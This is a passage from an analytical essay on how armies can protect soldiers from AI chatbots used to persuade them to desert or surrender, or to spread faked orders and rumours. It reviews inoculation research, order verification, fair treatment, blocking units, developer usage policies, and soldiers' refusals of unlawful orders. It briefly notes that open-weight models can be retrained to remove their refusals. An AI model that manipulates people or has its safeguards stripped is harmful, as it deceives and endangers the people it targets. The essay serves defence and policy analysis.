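The warning may have blocked more than half of the actual persuasion. The AI usually argued against a person's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, whatever they have heard in between. Some of the measured change may therefore not have been persuasion, and a warning could not have prevented it. But Orchinik and Rand measured views right after the conversation, so their results do not show whether the protection would last a week.

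Telling soldiers that a chatbot may have a hidden aim probably matters more than telling them it is a machine. According to its title, a study cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. Warnings may also protect opinions better than actions. In the e-book experiment described earlier, a warning and labels on the sponsored books did not significantly change what people chose. Warnings would help most against an enemy posing as a friend, because a soldier who knows he is talking to the enemy hardly needs one.

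Inoculation adds practice to the warning. Trainers show people a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explain how it works, so that they recognize it later. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five trials with 11,759 people that tested how long the protection lasts. In one trial, people read a text that prepared them for a misleading petition about climate science. The benefit over a control group was 0.74 standard deviations immediately afterwards, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days.

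Videos also worked for up to a month, but the effect of an online game was no longer statistically significant after nine days. How well people resisted depended mainly on how much of the lesson they remembered. Repeating the text after eight days greatly improved their memory of it, but the extra protection three weeks later was too small to distinguish from chance. An army would probably have to repeat the training about once a month, which is harder at the front than in barracks.

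A trial on Instagram found a more lasting effect. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* describes a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, shown as an advertisement to young adults in Britain. About 60% of those who watched at least half of it could identify the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of a control group, and the gap was just as wide five months later. But the researchers could not assign users to the groups completely at random, and fewer than 1% of the users they approached in the first round answered the one-question quiz. People who watched the video may already have been more interested in the subject.

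Learning to spot manipulation does not always make people better at judging what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation training helped participants spot emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true claims from false ones only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and articles. In a conversation, an AI can mix manipulation with real help, and nobody knows how well the training works there.

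The evidence on civilians is reassuring for commanders who might worry that such training would make soldiers distrust their own side. *AI Watchdog* also cites a combined analysis of 33 experiments that found no general rise in distrust, and Swedish Defence University's *We can get better at detecting disinformation without losing trust* (2025) reports the same from two studies of its own. *Protecting Servicemembers from MDM*, a study of how to protect American troops from false and misleading information, found that no single method met all its criteria and recommended combining inoculation, fact-checking and media literacy in one programme.

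None of these methods helps against a true message. If an AI correctly tells a soldier that his company has had no leave for fourteen months and that the neighbouring company has just lost half its men, there is no trick for him to spot.

### Checking orders and correcting rumours

A faked order to surrender needs a different defence, because it relies on soldiers' obedience. A lieutenant who hears his commander's voice on the radio can ask for a code that only headquarters and his unit know, or call back on a separate line. Written orders can carry a digital signature, which shows that the sender holds a particular secret key and that nobody has altered the text.

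These checks take time, and they fail when the lieutenant most needs them. If jamming has cut his other lines, he must either obey an order he cannot verify or ignore one that may be real. An army that tells him to ignore unverified orders could lose his unit because he ignored a real order to withdraw. It makes sense to require the strictest checks for orders that are rare and hard to reverse, such as surrender, and lighter ones for everyday orders. An enemy who captures a radio and its codes can still pass the checks until headquarters changes the codes.

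Rumours are harder to control than orders, because soldiers don't need anyone's permission to act on them. In the earlier example, a trusted sender reported that the next company had gone. This lowered *p* to 0.38, below the soldier's cut-off of 0.4, so he left. Suppose that before he leaves, headquarters announces that the company is still there, and he thinks it would say so 95% of the time if that were true. If he thinks it would say the same only 5% of the time after a real departure, his estimate of the chance that the company has left falls from 69% to 11%, *p* rises to 0.74, and he stays. If he thinks it would also say so 95% of the time after a real departure, the announcement gives him no information, and he leaves.

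An army therefore needs a record of admitting bad news before its reassurances can calm anyone. It also has to know what is happening. Christina Harward of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in *How Telegram became a death sentence for Russian soldiers*, says that Russian soldiers and junior commanders habitually lie to their superiors about the situation at the front. A headquarters that receives such reports may unknowingly broadcast a false correction. A live call from the supposedly missing company would be better evidence than any statement from headquarters.

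Even a true correction may not undo all the damage. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reviews research showing that people keep relying on false information after it has been retracted. Warning them beforehand reduces this effect but does not eliminate it, and a specific explanation of how the effect works reduces it more than a general caution. Ukrainian officials did something like this in 2022, when they warned people to expect a fake surrender video about two weeks before one appeared. But an army that denies every rumour also spreads the rumours, and may look frightened, as Ghana's government did when it broadcast warnings about Jerry Rawlings.

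### Pay, rest and fair treatment

The soldiers most open to an AI's suggestions already want to leave, so an army can protect itself by giving them less reason to. Rest is probably both the most valuable thing it can offer an exhausted brigade and the hardest to provide. A brigade needs 3,000 soldiers to keep 2,000 in the line while a third of them rest. Ukraine cannot easily find the extra 1,000 because so many soldiers have already left, and the shortage makes those who remain more tired.

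Some improvements need fewer people. Paying Afghan soldiers on time would have removed one of the Taliban's best arguments. A legal way to change units could turn some Ukrainian desertions into transfers, though the worst commanders might then lose most of their soldiers. With a trusted complaint channel, an army can learn about a cancelled leave or an abandoned crew before a soldier tells an enemy chatbot about it. The channel fails if officers punish soldiers who use it. The Iranian major who fled to Azerbaijan said colleagues who asked for better food were arrested as spies.

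The broadest evidence on fair treatment comes from *Divided Armies* (2020) by the political scientist Jason Lyall, which covers 229 belligerents in 250 wars since 1800. Lyall scored each army's inequality from 0, if the state fully included every ethnic group in the army before the war, to 1, if it violently repressed them all (interview with Mendez-Beck and Leaver, *Q&A with Members*). The score is the share of soldiers from repressed groups plus half the share from marginalized groups, which faced discrimination but not violence. An army with 50% of its soldiers from included groups, 30% from marginalized groups and 20% from repressed groups scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.35.

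According to the magazine Strange Matters, armies with higher inequality scores had more mass desertion and defection, which Lyall defines as more than 10% of the force deserting or defecting. For extremely unequal armies, the predicted probability of mass desertion and of losing more soldiers than they killed was 75%, according to Revkin (2022), in *The Costs of Social Inequality for Military Effectiveness*. Lyall found that army size, type of government and conscription could not explain the results on their own.

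Lyall gives three reasons for the pattern. Soldiers from a mistreated group do not expect to share in the benefits of victory, which lowers *b* in the earlier rule. They and soldiers from other groups trust each other less, which lowers *p*. Repression also strengthens ties within the group, so its members can plan an escape together and keep it secret. Most private campaigns would struggle to get soldiers to act together, but members of such a group may already know whom they can trust.

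Lyall's favourite example is the Mahdi's state, in what is now Sudan. The Mahdi built an inclusive army that drove out Egyptian and British forces by 1885. His successor, the Khalifa, attacked many of the groups that had joined the army but kept conscripting their men, until nearly two thirds of his soldiers came from groups he had repressed. When Britain invaded in 1896, many of them deserted or defected, and the Khalifa killed some of his own men to make the rest fight.

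The score has only three levels of treatment and ignores class and sex. States that repress minorities may also have other weaknesses that the data do not capture. The score measures what happened before a war, so a government cannot change it after an invasion has begun. The government can still promote soldiers from excluded groups and share the most dangerous work fairly, though those soldiers may not believe that this will last.

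### Punishment and blocking units

An army that cannot give soldiers good reasons to stay may try to frighten them. In the earlier example, placing troops behind a soldier to shoot anyone who retreats may raise *k*, his cost of leaving, from 2 to 6. That equals his cost of fighting, so the cut-off falls from 40% to zero and he stays even if he expects everyone else to run. In principle, this is the strongest defence against a cascade.

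*Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2025) measured what the Soviet Union gained in the Second World War by threatening its own soldiers with violence to keep them fighting. The study used the records of millions of soldiers to follow 1,048 Soviet divisions, and counted the officers in each from the NKVD, the security police. These officers were there to catch deserters and disloyal soldiers, and they commanded blocking companies, which patrolled behind the front to stop soldiers from fleeing. Doubling the number of NKVD officers was associated with about two fewer missing soldiers and three more deaths per division each month. Fewer soldiers also won medals for bravery, which suggests that fear made them obey orders but discouraged them from doing more.

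Lyall and Zhukov also compared two similar divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in autumn 1941. The percentages for killed, missing and captured soldiers are shares of each division's recorded losses.

| | 168th Division | 90th Division |
|---|---|---|
| NKVD officers | 57 | 1 |
| Killed, September | 30.6% | 11.6% |
| Missing, September | 54% | 73% |
| Killed, October | 33.9% | 18.9% |
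| Captured, October | 3.7% | 20.2% |
| Soldiers awarded medals for bravery | 1.8% | 5% |

The 168th launched repeated counterattacks with heavy losses, sometimes without using available artillery support. The 90th recorded only one counterattack in six weeks, because its commanders feared that soldiers would use an advance to slip away. By 10 October, its commanders reported only 600 soldiers available for duty. The 90th's medals are weak evidence that it held its ground bravely, since many of the soldiers who received them were fighting their way out.

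The NKVD sent more officers to units it expected to run, which should have made coercion look less effective than it was. But most records of the blocking companies are still secret, and the number of officers is only a rough measure of how harshly they acted. Prewar terror seems to have had similar effects. *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2024) found that Soviet soldiers from places with more repression were less likely to shirk and more likely to fight to the death, but won fewer medals for bravery.

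In 526 battles between 1939 and 2011, armies with blocking units likewise had fewer missing soldiers and more dead and wounded. They won 28% of their wars, compared with 37% for other armies. There is little sign that blocking units help an army win, though they may not have caused the defeats, because an army that is already losing has more reason to use them.

Repression made Soviet soldiers obey, yet repressed groups in *Divided Armies* were prone to desert in large numbers. Both can be true if fear works only while someone is there to carry out the threat. The men of the 90th Division had grown up under the same government as those of the 168th, but they had only one NKVD officer among them, and many left. Soldiers in a blocking unit can become demoralized too, and if they leave, the troops in front of them lose their main reason to stay.

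Lyall and Zhukov cite reports that Russia has used such methods in Ukraine. "If we go back, they'll shoot us," one soldier said. An AI would find it hard to persuade him to retreat, but he might listen to an offer of safety on the other side. Lyall and Zhukov also suggest that an enemy could use information campaigns to stir up resentment of harsh treatment. Surveillance may reveal a campaign early, but soldiers who know their messages are being read will stop complaining where officers can hear. Punishing people on suspicion can also drive away committed soldiers, as McLauchlin found in Spain.

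### Rules for AI developers

AI companies can forbid customers from using their models for such campaigns and train the models to refuse. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all mention manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models. Google DeepMind tests its models for harmful manipulation under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its equivalent policy, and said it would address it through rules on how models behave and how customers use them. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits influence operations on behalf of governments.

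The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the serious risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Both would do little to stop a hostile army from using AI persuasion, because the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to obey it.

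These rules also fit the problem badly. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, but a soldier who surrenders and survives the war may be better off than if he had ignored the message. Google DeepMind's researchers also count the use of manipulative tactics as manipulation, whatever the outcome. But in their policy experiments these tactics did not clearly make the model more persuasive, so a developer could remove guilt-tripping, threats and false urgency from its model and keep most of its influence.

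Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken these limits further. Users can retrain them to remove their refusals and run them without an account that the developer could close. A state would not need a leading company's model to persuade people, as the study of 19 models showed, and it could also train its own.

Company safeguards may still stop small groups without technical skill, and staff who monitor accounts can discover a campaign, as OpenAI did with several covert ones in 2024. But stricter refusals would also affect people who need help. A conscript may want to know how to surrender without being shot, or whether an order to fire on prisoners is legal. A single question like that looks much the same whether he or someone preparing a campaign asks it.

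### Machines that cannot refuse

An army can also protect itself by needing fewer people, since messages about family or captivity can't persuade a drone to turn back. The case for this is strong in a country like Ukraine, which is short of soldiers and fighting an invasion. Machines could take over some of the watches that exhaust its infantry, and fewer soldiers would die. Machines also don't loot or take revenge for a dead friend.

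The same change would remove the soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. On 26 February 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, soldiers in Petrograd shot demonstrators on their officers' orders. The next morning men from one of the regiments involved mutinied, other regiments followed, and the tsar abdicated within a week. For the government this was a disastrous mass defection, but many people would say the soldiers were right to stop shooting.

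Whether refusals can stop an order depends heavily on how many people are needed to carry it out. Suppose a commander orders 100 soldiers to fire on a crowd and needs at least 70 to obey. If each has a 40% chance of refusing and they decide independently, the order fails more than 97% of the time. Now suppose one operator can do the job with armed drones, and the commander can try five operators in turn. With the same 40% chance of each refusing, all five refuse and the order fails only about 1% of the time.

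A commander's need for many soldiers doesn't always protect civilians. If each of the 100 soldiers had only a 20% chance of refusing, the commander would still get the 70 he needs more than 99% of the time. In January 2026, so few members of Iran's security forces refused orders that the killing of protesters continued. Relying on soldiers' consciences works only when many of them object and are not too frightened to say so.

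People who value this check have reason to be wary of the other defences too. A phone ban that blocks an enemy's chatbot also stops a mother from calling to beg her son not to shoot his neighbours. Blocking units punish soldiers who refuse to burn a village as well as those who run from an invader. By contrast, fair pay, regular leave and honest information help armies keep soldiers who believe in what they are doing without forcing the others to obey.

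Engineers could try to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. A drone with a reliable rule against attacking unarmed crowds would apply it on every flight and, unlike a soldier, could not be threatened with a court-martial. But recognizing an unlawful order often requires knowing what is happening outside the camera's view, and whoever controls the software could delete the rule. Requiring two people to approve any change would make that harder, provided the second person does not answer to the commander who wants the crowd dispersed.
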